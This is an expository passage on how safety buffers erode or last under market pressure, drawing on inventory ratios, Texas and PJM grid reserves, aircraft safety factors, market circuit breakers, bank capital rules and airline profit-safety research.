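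The ratio of inventories to sales has fallen since 2024. FRED's *Total Business* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows it at 1.38 in October 2025 and 1.33 in February 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Sales Outpace Business Inventory Growth in September* (2026) reported 1.33 again for September 2026. That is about two days' less stock than in September 2024, and no more than before the pandemic.

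Inventories differ by sector. The 2022 figures below come from Haver Analytics' *U.S. Business Inventories Continue to Rise*, and the others from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing and Trade Inventories and Sales, March 2026* (2026).

| Months of sales held in stock | August 2022 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Retailers | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
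| Wholesalers | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 |

Wholesalers have cut their stock the most relative to sales. Dow Jones' *U.S. Wholesalers' Inventories Rose in September* (2026) reports that their inventory-to-sales ratio fell from 1.34 in September 2025 to 1.21 in September 2026, a drop of about four days' sales. Manufacturers still held more in March 2026 than in August 2022. *The Cost of Delivery Delays* (Carreras-Valle and Ferrari, 2025) finds that manufacturers' ratio had kept rising since 2018, even though imports were coming from nearer countries, which should have reduced it. The paper attributes the rise to longer and more frequent delays. If that is right, manufacturers kept extra stock because delays continued, and not only because they remembered 2020.

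These ratios fell because sales grew faster than inventories. In the year to March 2026, the dollar value of inventories rose by 2.0%, while sales rose by 7.1%. Retailers and wholesalers kept adding stock that summer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Advance Economic Indicators Report, August 2026* (2026). As in the hospital that filled up by taking more patients for the same beds, the buffer shrank relative to demand without any manager having to decide to cut anything.

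The inventory-to-sales ratio can overstate the loss of spare stock. The Census Bureau does not adjust these figures for price changes, and higher prices affect sales figures before inventory figures because firms bought some of their stock earlier. A firm with more customers also needs less spare stock per customer, since changes in their demand partly cancel out. The bureau revised its retail and wholesale figures in autumn 2026, so comparisons between the newest total and older ones are approximate.

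The United States raised tariffs sharply in 2025, which gave importers a reason to buy early, but the ratio of inventories to sales stayed at 1.37 or 1.38 from June to October, according to FRED. If some importers did stockpile, either the amounts were small compared with all American inventories or sales rose along with them. Stock that a firm buys to beat a tariff is also a poor buffer against shortages, because the firm means to sell it.

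Across American business as a whole, stocks recovered after 2021 to roughly their old level, with no lasting increase, though manufacturers are a partial exception. The Japanese evidence ends in mid-2021, too early to settle whether Japan saw a lasting increase. Zhang and Doan, in *From just-in-time to just-in-case*, considered it premature to conclude that manufacturers had completely abandoned just-in-time.

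### From stock to safety buffers

Inventory should be one of the easier buffers to keep, because a firm that holds too little loses its own sales. By one estimate, carmakers worldwide lost $210 billion of production in the year to September 2021, which gave them a strong reason to hold more chips. A chemical company may never pay for most of the damage from a leak, so it has less reason to restore safety checks it has cut. If inventories that protect the firms holding them return only to their old level after a crisis, safety buffers that mainly protect others should recover more slowly.

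Much of the decline in inventories since the 1980s removed stock that firms no longer needed, because they had learned to change over machines faster and order in smaller amounts. Firms that cut stock for this reason have given no sign that they would also cut safety checks, which are still needed because better scheduling does not make a toxic chemical less dangerous.

One firm's buffer can also leave others with less. While Harman was short of chips, it had to set some aside for Toyota, which left fewer for its other customers. The stock protected Toyota's production, so it would look like a success in data on individual firms, but it added no chips to the world's supply during the shortage.

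The totals also combine stock that protects lives with stock that doesn't. A distributor that runs down $1 million of surgical masks lowers the ratio as much as one that runs down $1 million of garden furniture. California's masks and ventilators were such a tiny part of the country's inventories that losing them would not have visibly changed the national ratio.

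## Electricity reserve margins under market pressure

Spare generating capacity is easier to track than stock in warehouses, because grid operators set a target for it and publish how close they come. The reserve margin is this spare capacity as a percentage of expected peak demand. A region that expects a peak of 100 gigawatts (GW) and has 120 GW of capacity has a margin of 20%. Grids need this buffer because plants break down, forecasts are sometimes wrong, and batteries can cover a large shortfall for only a few hours.

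Most North American planners aim for a reserve margin large enough that they expect supply shortages to cut off customers on only one day in ten years. The rule is based on the number of days, not on how many people lose power or for how long. It also excludes outages on local distribution networks. These account for 80% of all interruptions, according to the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), a yearly outlook from NERC, which writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's grid.

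Planners also have to make an assumption about whether plants fail independently. Suppose a region has a peak demand of 100 GW and 120 plants of 1 GW each, which gives it a 20% reserve margin, and any given plant has a 5% chance of being out of action. If breakdowns are independent, about six plants will be down at the peak, and the chance of losing the 21 that would cause a shortage is less than one in a million. But if a hard freeze raises every plant's chance of failure to 30%, about 36 will be down and the region will be about 16 GW short with the same 20% margin.

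### Why a rarely used plant cannot pay its way

In a competitive electricity market, the price in most hours is roughly the running cost of the most expensive plant needed at the time. When a plant built for peak demand runs, it is usually the most expensive one, so the price covers its fuel and little else. Suppose such a plant costs its owner $120,000 a year for each megawatt (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt), whether or not it runs. If it runs for 50 hours a year, it has to earn an average of $2,400 per megawatt-hour above its fuel cost to cover that.

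Prices rise that far only when supply is nearly exhausted, and regulators cap them because sellers could otherwise charge customers who cannot respond to prices almost anything during a shortage. Until 2022 the cap in Texas was $9,000 per megawatt-hour, so the plant would have needed about 13 hours a year at that price. A grid that meets the one-in-ten rule averages only 0.3 hours of shortage a year if each shortage lasts three hours. Meeting the reserve target therefore leaves too few shortages to pay for the reserve. Economists call the resulting shortfall in revenue *missing money*.

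Texas accepts the gap. It sets no binding reserve margin and relies mainly on energy prices, which its grid operator raises automatically as spare capacity falls. Other regions pay for capacity as well as energy. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It estimates how much capacity it will need in a future year, holds an auction, pays the winners for each megawatt they promise to have available, and penalizes them if they fail to provide it in an emergency.

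As theory predicts, the Texas reserve margin has often been thinner. It was about 8% going into the summer of 2019, against a target of 13.75%. Prices hit the price cap that August, but the operator did not have to cut anyone off.

### Texas froze three times

In December 1989 a freeze forced blackouts in Texas, and the state's utility commission recommended that companies winterise their plants, for example by insulating pipes and heating instruments, but did not require it. On 2 February 2011 another freeze forced the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main Texas grid, to cut 4,000 MW of demand, and 3.2 million customers lost power. Investigators from NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that 210 generating units had failed, run below capacity or not started. They also found that companies had let the 1989 measures lapse, and that many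 plants that failed in 1989 had failed again.

The investigators repeated the advice to winterise. Texas lawmakers required reports on companies' emergency plans but did not require companies to protect their plants. ERCOT visited plants and made suggestions but could not fine owners who ignored them.

For the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecast a peak of about 57,700 MW and counted on about 82,500 MW of capacity, a margin of 43%. In mid-February 2021, severe cold lasted for days. ERCOT estimated that demand would have reached 76,800 MW if everyone had stayed connected, far above the forecast but still below the capacity it had counted on. But an average of 34,000 MW of that capacity was unavailable for more than two days. ERCOT ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 MW, and some lasted about 70 hours. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days,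 and the state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm.

FERC and NERC investigated again and found that frozen equipment caused 44% of the plant failures across Texas and its neighbours, and that fuel problems, mainly with natural gas, caused another 31%. About four in five of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the minimum that the owner said the unit was designed for. This is erosion, because ERCOT still counted the plants as capacity but they could not deliver what the count assumed.

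Missing money doesn't fully explain why owners left their plants unprotected, because a plant that kept running in 2021 could earn a lot. The regulator held prices at the limit of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for most of four days, and eighty hours at that price brings in $720,000 per megawatt. An owner who expected a repeat of 2011, when the blackouts lasted about eight hours, would have expected $72,000 per megawatt, or $7,200 a year if such a freeze came once a decade. For a 500 MW plant that is still $3.6 million a year, probably enough to justify basic winterising. Owners may have doubted that gas would reach them in a freeze, or may have stopped thinking about the last one.

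El Paso is a useful comparison because it lies outside both the ERCOT grid and the competitive market. Its utility is a regulated monopoly that can recover approved costs from customers. After blackouts in 2011, the utility winterised its plants, and in 2021 very few of its customers lost power. This fits the idea that market pressure removes protection, although the cold in El Paso was milder in 2021 than in 2011.

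Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, is evidence against blaming competition for blackouts. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility with no competitors in its territory, ordered rolling blackouts for the first time in its history, and so did Duke Energy's monopoly utilities in the Carolinas. PJM, which pays plants to be available, avoided blackouts but lost about 47,000 MW, nearly a quarter of its generation. These payments had secured plenty of plants but did not ensure that they would run in a freeze.

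### Rules after the blackouts

Texas passed a law in June 2021 that requires power companies, and the gas facilities that supply them, to prepare for extreme weather. Inspectors check the plants, and violations can bring fines of up to $1 million a day. NERC's cold-weather standards, which FERC approved, now apply nationally. Texas also lowered its price limit to $5,000 per megawatt-hour, which protects customers but widens the missing-money gap. The state has since lent public money to companies building gas plants.

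Winter Storm Fern tested the grid in January 2026. NERC's chief executive told Congress that it was a near miss (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). About a million people lost power when ice brought down local lines, but no grid operator had to cut customers off for lack of supply. Generation outages were far below those of 2021 and 2022, and Robb credits years of winterising. Operators still declared 26 energy emergencies, two at the highest level, and the federal government issued twenty emergency orders. The storm was also less cold than first forecast, and closed schools and businesses reduced demand. Winterising probably helped, but Fern was an easier test than 2021.

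The 1989 advice lapsed over 21 years in which nobody could be fined for ignoring it. The new rules are only five years old, so it is too early to know whether fines and inspections will keep companies from cutting back in the same way.

### Surplus, then shortage, in PJM

For most of the past decade, PJM's auctions bought more reserve than the one-in-ten rule required, which counts against the claim that competition cuts buffers to the minimum. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Delivery years begin in June, and the price is what PJM pays per megawatt of capacity per day.

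| Delivery year | Target margin | Margin bought | Price per MW per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 16.1% | 19.8% | $165 |
| 2020/21 | 15.5% | 23.3% | $77 |
| 2022/23 | 14.9% | 19.9% | $50 |
| 2024/25 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $29 |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $270 |
| 2026/27 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $329 |
| 2027/28 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $333 |
| 2028/29 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $325 |

PJM changed how it rates plants' reliability starting in 2025/26, so margins from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. PJM's target has also risen. The 14.7% margin for 2028/29 equals the target for 2021/22, so part of the present shortfall comes from a higher estimate of how much reserve is needed.

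The surplus also helped cause its own disappearance by keeping prices low. At $29 per megawatt per day, a plant earned about $10,600 per megawatt in a year, less than a tenth of what the peaking plant in the earlier example needs. The supply that PJM could call on fell from about 214,000 MW for 2021/22 to 196,000 MW for 2025/26. A market should let surplus plants close when demand is flat. But data centres then increased demand, and PJM needed the capacity back sooner than companies could build it.

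In December 2025, PJM as a whole missed its reliability requirement at auction for the first time since the market began in 2007. At the next auction, in July 2026, it fell short by 6,831 MW. PJM (2026) stresses that this shortfall does not mean it will be unable to meet demand in 2028/29, only that it would run with thinner reserves and more risk.

The July price hit a cap that PJM had agreed with the governors of its states. To test whether the cap caused the shortage, PJM reran the auction without it. The price rose to $555 and the total bill rose by $13.3 billion, but the auction bought only 77 MW more because nearly every plant that could take part already had. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers if there had been no cap, and a rerun of one auction can't show how many new plants a higher price would attract over ten years. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap,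 reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy says the current system neither brings new capacity online nor encourages customers to cut their use. She warns of "an intervention doom loop", in which one emergency measure leads to another.

PJM responded by planning an emergency purchase of new capacity. In July 2026 the board of PJM (2026) rejected a voluntary version because it was not confident that enough buyers would sign up. The mandatory plan would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per MW per day. Buying the whole shortfall at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 per person served, but PJM wants the data centres and other large users driving growth to pay. FERC largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months to settle disputes such as who pays. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM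 Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes a revised version that would start on 1 March 2027.

PJM also tried to keep new users from drawing on everyone else's reserve. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* explains that, under the plan, a large new user would bring its own capacity, have the emergency purchase cover its needs, or accept possible cuts when the region ran short. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan for cutting off such users, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

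### How real is the shortage?

PJM is one of many regions with this problem. NERC forecasts that summer peak demand across the continent will rise by 224 GW in ten years, mostly because of data centres, and that 13 of its 23 assessment areas will have trouble securing enough supply. Robb puts confirmed and announced closures of old plants over the decade at more than 105 GW. That is about 10 GW less than a year earlier, because owners are keeping some plants open longer.

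The consultancy Grid Strategies, in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026), agrees that margins are tightening but argues that NERC overstates the danger. It objects that NERC holds supply to a stricter standard than demand. NERC counts a new power plant only after the developer has signed an agreement to connect, but it counts a data centre once the plans are firm enough for grid studies. Developers often pursue several sites and intend to build on only some, and many utilities have a reason to forecast high demand because regulators let them earn a return on new infrastructure.

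Brooks and colleagues also point out that NERC counts only imports under firm contract, although regions rely on their neighbours in emergencies. In the 2021 freeze, the Midwest grid operator imported over 13 GW and passed 5 GW on to a neighbouring region. ERCOT could not do the same because it has only small links to other grids. Even after allowing for the many planned plants that developers will abandon, they find that enough could connect by 2030 to remove most of the shortfalls. With more imports and lower data-centre demand as well, every region could meet its summer needs.

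The complaint about unequal standards is persuasive. The result for 2030 is less persuasive because it is for summer, and solar panels contribute little on a dark winter evening. According to Robb, wind, solar and batteries make up only 7% of the capacity available at the winter peak. Brooks and colleagues wrote for four environmental groups that favour renewable power, and NERC relies on figures from the utilities, so neither side's numbers come from a disinterested source.

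Later events have supported the doubts about demand. Utilities in PJM's region lowered their forecasts for large users in autumn 2026. Analysts at the bank Jefferies then estimated that the emergency purchase could shrink from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, state consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centres out of the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that holding the auction as planned would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. A future year's reserve margin depends partly on forecast demand, so it can fall or recover without anyone closing or building a plant.

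### Does one day in ten years buy too much?

Many economists think the target is too strict. If a peaking plant costs $120,000 per megawatt a year and prevents 0.3 hours of shortage, customers pay $400,000 for each megawatt-hour it saves. That is $400 for a kilowatt-hour, about as much electricity as a refrigerator uses in a day. This estimate is too high because the plant is also useful when supply is tight but there is no blackout. But if those hours covered half its cost, the price would still be $200 per kilowatt-hour, far more than most customers would pay to avoid a short blackout.

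The newsvendor rule leads to the same conclusion, since the best stock depends on what a shortage costs. Economists at the consultancy Brattle, working for ERCOT in 2014, estimated that a reserve margin of about 10% would cost Texas least overall, while limiting shortages to one day in ten years would require about 14%. On this view, a grid that falls below its official target may be cutting wasteful spare capacity.

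The argument's weakness is the value it puts on lost power. Typical estimates are for cuts of about an hour, rotated among neighbourhoods, but the 2021 blackouts lasted for days in freezing weather. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the storm's economic cost at $80 billion to $130 billion. Texans went without at most 1.4 million megawatt-hours (20,000 MW for 70 hours), so the loss was at least $57,000 per megawatt-hour. Some of that damage came from the cold itself, but the figure is still over six times the $9,000 price limit. The one-day-in-ten-years rule may therefore be too strict for brief shortages and too weak for long ones, because it treats a three-hour cut to a few thousand homes the same as a day of statewide blackouts.

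Raising the reserve margin would have been a poor way to prevent those long blackouts. ERCOT already had a 43% margin on paper, and more plants with the same unprotected pipes would mostly have frozen too.

### Stripped slack and outgrown slack

Texas in 2021 and PJM in 2026 both ran short of reserve, but for different reasons. Texas companies had skipped a known, fairly cheap protection, and the official margin did not reflect this. In PJM, demand outgrew supply. According to PJM, the auction for 2026/27 attracted nearly 2,700 MW of new capacity, while forecast peak demand rose by more than 5,400 MW. A single power company's accounts would look normal in such a case, because nobody has cut anything.

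The remedies also differ. A regulator can order companies to insulate pipes and inspect the work before the next winter, but new power plants take longer. Robb cites research that finds a median of about 33 months between a plant's agreement to connect to the grid and the start of operation. PJM held its July auction about 23 months before the delivery year, so a plant whose owner signed an agreement that day would typically have opened ten months late. PJM's rerun of the auction suggests that paying more for capacity cannot fix a shortage in that time. The faster options are to keep old plants open, persuade users to cut back at peaks, or make new users wait.

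Competition makes it hard to delay connecting data centres until new power plants are ready. A data centre that connects early gains business for its owner, while everyone on the grid shares the higher risk of a blackout. Each developer therefore has a reason to connect before the new plants are ready, even if all of them would prefer a more reliable grid.

Growth in demand also uses up slack that the reserve margin does not measure. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) reports that data centres' nearly constant demand makes the grid harder to run in spring and autumn. Owners usually shut plants down for maintenance in those seasons because demand is low. If they have to postpone that work to meet demand, more plants will break down at the next peak, and a shortage that began with growth will start to resemble the Texas one.

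## Buffers that have lasted

Texas power companies let their winter protections lapse between 1989 and 2011, but some buffers have lasted much longer under cost pressure. Aircraft builders have kept the same strength margin since the 1930s, and American stock exchanges have had a rule that stops trading in a crash since 1988. Banks have a more mixed record. Regulators made them hold much more capital after the 2008 financial crisis but have recently begun to ease those requirements.

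### The factor of 1.5 in aircraft structures

An airliner's designers calculate the *limit load*, the largest load they expect its structure to meet in service. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires them to multiply it by 1.5, unless another rule provides otherwise. A wing expected to bear at most 100 tonnes must therefore be able to carry 150. The requirement was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR, and small aeroplanes have the same factor.

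In the early 1920s American aircraft designers used a nominal safety factor of 2, and the loads they designed for varied with the type of aircraft. The US Air Corps wanted one standard for all types. It adopted a factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Nobody derived 1.5 from a formula. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, explains that aircraft already flying with roughly that margin had proved safe.

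Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would cut an aircraft's structural weight by 4%, and lowering it to 1.25 would cut it by 10.5%. They also offer a simple way to estimate the added risk. It assumes that loads follow a bell curve centred on zero, that the limit load lies three standard deviations out, and that the structure is exactly as strong as the rule requires. With a factor of 1.5, about one load in 290,000 would break the structure. With 1.4 the figure is one in 75,000, which makes a break about four times as likely, and with 1.25 it is one in 11,000.

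Spacecraft designers did accept a lower safety factor. US Air Force engineers chose 1.4 for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, and paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA programmes later used the 1.4 without the 1.1 and compensated with other safeguards, such as updating the steering software on launch day to limit the loads. When engineers from all of NASA's centres wrote a common standard in the 1990s, they kept 1.4 even for spacecraft without crews, because a lower factor would have saved little weight for the added risk.

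There has been a similar debate about drones, because they carry nobody. *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)*, a US military bulletin, describes a factor of 1.5 as a proven balance between efficiency and risk that also compensates for problems in design, manufacture and maintenance. Zipay and colleagues insist that it does not cover poor design or manufacturing faults. If engineers disagree about what a buffer is for, several groups may each be relying on it to cover their own mistakes.

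The real margin can also shrink while the required safety factor stays at 1.5. Suppose engineers in the 1950s estimated the largest load on a wing at 100 tonnes when it was really 90, and their rough strength calculations led them to build a wing that could carry 180 tonnes instead of the required 150. Engineers with better tools would calculate the load correctly as 90 tonnes and build a wing that could carry exactly 135. Both wings satisfy the rule, but the first can carry twice its real load and the second only 1.5 times.

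Sensburg, Bartsch and Bergmann (1987) set out both sides of this argument in *Ultimate Factor for Structural Design of Modern Fighters*. Better predictions of load and stress seem to justify a lower factor, but the same methods let designers use more of the structure's strength, so aircraft may be no safer than before. Zipay and colleagues recommend saving weight in this way instead of lowering the factor, by dropping arbitrary allowances for uncertainty, tightening manufacturing tolerances and selecting stronger batches of metal. Each measure may be sound engineering, but together they use up strength that nobody had counted as a buffer.

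That uncounted strength probably helped save a China Airlines Boeing 747 in 1985, when it rolled over near San Francisco and fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The people aboard felt forces of up to five times gravity. Airliners typically have a limit of 2.5 times gravity, so the rule guarantees only 3.75 times at the design weight. The aircraft had burned most of its fuel, which probably also helped it survive.

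### Stock-market trading halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that a planned pause in trading was better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted one the next year and have changed it repeatedly since, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

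| Year | Fall that triggers the first halt | Length of the halt | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 1 hour | The 1987 crash |
| 1996 | 250 points | 30 minutes | Faster handling of orders |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 30 minutes | The Dow had roughly tripled |
| 1998 | 10% | Up to 1 hour | The first halts, in October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7% | 15 minutes | The "flash crash" of May 2010 |

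The original trigger grew more sensitive as the Dow rose, though nobody had decided to change it. A 250-point fall went from 12% of the index to about 4%, so a routine bad day could have stopped the market. The exchanges raised the trigger in early 1997, but not by enough. That October, a fall of 4.5% set off a 30-minute halt, though prices had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. A second halt then closed the market early. The industry agreed that neither halt had been justified, and in April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first trigger at 10%.

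In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, without reaching the trigger for a market-wide trading halt. In response, the exchanges lowered the trigger to 7% and based it on the broader S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% now halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The 2012 rules stopped the market four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the halt came one second after trading opened. Each time, all the companies in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and recommended permanently adopting the rules, which were still officially a trial.

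The working group was made up of representatives of the exchanges and their industry regulator, with advisers from trading firms, so the industry was judging its own rule. The group also couldn't know what prices would have done without the halts, and on all four days the index fell further after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares trading affected by the halts with other trading. It finds that prices were more volatile immediately after the market reopened, but that the halts increased trading volume and supported purchases of the hardest-hit shares. These results are mixed but fairly favourable to the halts.

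Critics also worry that a trigger causes panic, because investors rush to sell before it closes the market. In 2016 an advisory group cited evidence of this from China and wanted to return the trigger to 10%. The working group found no sign of it in 2020, though its evidence came from only a few days. On 11 March, for example, the index fell 6.07% but stopped short of the trigger.

Halts cost the exchanges very little trading revenue. From 1988 to the working group's report in 2021, they closed the market for about two hours in total, out of roughly 53,000 hours of trading, and many investors probably traded later instead of not at all. The exchanges must also all stop together, so customers cannot take their orders to a competitor. The exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, takes a favourable view of halts in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage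 Volatility*.

The circuit breakers are also tested across the industry four times a year, but their coverage has gaps. In 2020, staff at the exchange that trades index futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index, had to halt trading manually. This took about a minute each time, while some 4,400 contracts were traded. Optiver, a trading firm that supports the halts, notes in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the coordinated rules don't apply outside regular trading hours.

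### Bank capital

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital can lose 5% of its assets before it owes more than it owns. Regulators' risk-based rules require more capital against a business loan than against a government bond. Regulators also use the *leverage ratio*, which compares capital with all the bank's assets regardless of risk, as a backstop in case the risk estimates are wrong.

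After the 2008 crisis, American regulators required banks to hold more and better-quality capital. For the eight or so largest banking groups, they added a leverage buffer of 2% on top of the 3% minimum. In November 2025 they replaced this with a buffer equal to half of each group's surcharge for systemic risk, the danger its failure would pose to the whole financial system (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks*, 2025). They also capped the buffer at 1% for the banks these groups own, so those banks need at most 4% in total. The change took effect on 1 April 2026.

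Three governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explained their votes in papers all titled *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*. Stephen Miran (2025) voted for the change because he thinks a leverage ratio should not be what limits banks in ordinary times. When it is, a bank needs as much capital for a safe Treasury bond as for a risky loan, which encourages it to make the loan. Miran would have gone further by leaving Treasury bonds and central bank reserves out of the ratio. Lisa Cook (2025) accepted the case for some adjustment but thought the cut at the groups' banks was too large.

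Michael Barr (2025) also voted against the rule. He estimated that it would cut required capital by $219 billion (28%) for the groups' banks and by $13 billion (1.4%) for their parent companies. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) argues that the freed money will mostly stay inside each group, because other limits prevent the parents from paying it out. Barr replied that parents don't always rescue their banks, and cited Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. He also warned that banks would have more reason to make their assets look less risky, which a leverage ratio is meant to prevent.

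Regulators hoped that banks would use the extra room to trade more Treasury bonds, which would help that market in a crisis. Barr objected that banks that use up their spare capital in normal times will have none when a crisis comes. Rasmussen's drivers similarly responded to better brakes by going faster. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that banks were holding more Treasury bonds by October 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). That supports the regulators' hope, but the harder test is whether banks will keep buying when markets are in trouble.

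The easing has continued. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to change its stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). One change averages the results over two years. The Fed also expected to finish new risk-based rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). As proposed, the rules and the stress-test changes together would lower capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8%. The previous administration had proposed a 19% increase, which met heavy opposition (Roland 2026, *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*).

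At the meeting that launched the proposals, the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said "it has been almost two decades since the crisis". The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) gives reasons besides the passage of time, including overlapping rules and activity moving to lenders outside the banking system. Fed staff told the board that the changes might make bank failures and crises more likely, but only by "an immaterial amount". They expected requirements to remain at least as strict as before the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve (2026) says capital will stay well above its pre-2008 level.

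The buffer has partly failed, because regulators have reduced it, most sharply in the part meant to work when other measures fail. Most of what they added after 2008 remains. It will be hard to judge before the next crisis whether they have removed waste or protection.

### What helps a buffer last

These histories suggest five conditions that may help a buffer survive:

- The rule binds all competitors at once.
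- Compliance comes down to a simple number.
- The buffer costs little compared with the product.
- People see it work now and then.
- Someone other than the payer can enforce it.

A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of cutting a buffer, but a buffer can last without such a rule. Toyota chose to keep its chip stocks for almost ten years. Competitors can also emerge that a rule doesn't cover. Bowman told senators that nonbank lenders were gaining market share without facing the same capital standards as banks (Bloomberg Law, *Bowman Says Banks Need ‘Flexibility’ to Compete With Non-Banks*, 2026). Capital rules cover all banks but not all lenders, which has become an argument for easing them.

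A simple number is easy to check and hard to lower unnoticed, while a complicated formula gives each firm something to lobby for. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reports that JPMorganChase and Bank of America objected to a change in how the Fed calculates its systemic-risk surcharge, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. But the main complaint against the leverage ratio, one of the simplest bank rules, was its simplicity, since it treats safe and risky assets alike. A number can also stay in place when the protection it represents is gone, as with the Texas grid's 43% reserve margin before the 2021 blackouts.

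Low cost probably helped the trading halts last, while capital, which banks consider expensive, has faced much stronger opposition. Yet California stopped maintaining its medical stockpile to close about 1/4,700 of its budget gap, and aircraft have kept their spare strength although weight is expensive. NASA spent up to $50,000 for each pound it removed from the Space Shuttle, but still kept its general safety factor at 1.4.

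Seeing a buffer work helps it last only if people think it was needed. The 1997 trading halts led exchanges to loosen the rule within six months, whereas the 2020 halts strengthened the case for keeping it. The benefit of bank capital is harder to see, because a bank that would have failed without it looks like any other healthy bank.

An outside enforcer can refuse a request that a company would grant itself. Stock exchanges, for example, need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission to change their trading halts. But the FAA accepted Alaska Airlines' longer maintenance intervals, and the regulators who enforce bank capital rules have themselves eased them. Outside enforcement therefore protects a buffer only if the enforcer still wants to keep it.

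These few surviving buffers can't prove that the five conditions make buffers last. Five conditions that are each either present or absent make 32 combinations, far more than the number of cases here. The conditions also come from these same cases, so we should expect them to mostly fit. A list of lasting buffers also leaves out any that met all five conditions and disappeared anyway, just as accident reports leave out firms that cut their margins and came to no harm. A better test would compare many similar plants, some exposed to competition and some not, as researchers could do with American nuclear reactors after deregulation.

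## Statistical and experimental tests of the claim

Researchers have compared similar operations under different levels of financial pressure in airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants. Accidents or injuries usually rise when money is short, but they did not rise at the nuclear plants that American utilities sold to competitive owners. Other researchers have tested whether people take more risks after a lucky escape.

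### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used the accident records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) predicted its accidents in the following year. She used the earlier year's margin because accidents cost money, so a link between low profits and accidents in the same year could mean that the accidents had reduced the profits. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time.

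In her data, an operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The average airline had about 1.35 accidents a year, and roughly one in eight was fatal. The difference is therefore about one accident per airline every ten years, too small for any airline to have noticed in its own record.

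Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years to test whether well-run airlines are just good at both making money and avoiding accidents. This comparison removes the effect of any lasting difference in management. The estimated link between profits and safety became stronger and more precise, which makes it more likely that profits themselves affect safety, although management can also get better or worse over time.

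The effect was concentrated in smaller airlines. When a small airline's margin fell by ten points, its accidents rose by about 23% to 32%, depending on the model, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Because accidents are so rare that chance could explain this difference, Rose also studied incidents (hazardous events that stop short of an accident) at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. This time the groups clearly differed. Small airlines reported 4–8% fewer incidents for each extra point of margin, but the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable.

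That last result may reflect reporting more than safety, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents. Reported incidents on international flights were only 1–5% of the number Rose would have expected on similar domestic flights, which suggests that many international incidents went unreported.

Rose suggests that regulators may constrain large airlines more tightly, or that these airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year. If the first explanation is right, regulation would substitute for profits, because an airline that must meet a strict standard has less freedom to cut back when money is short.

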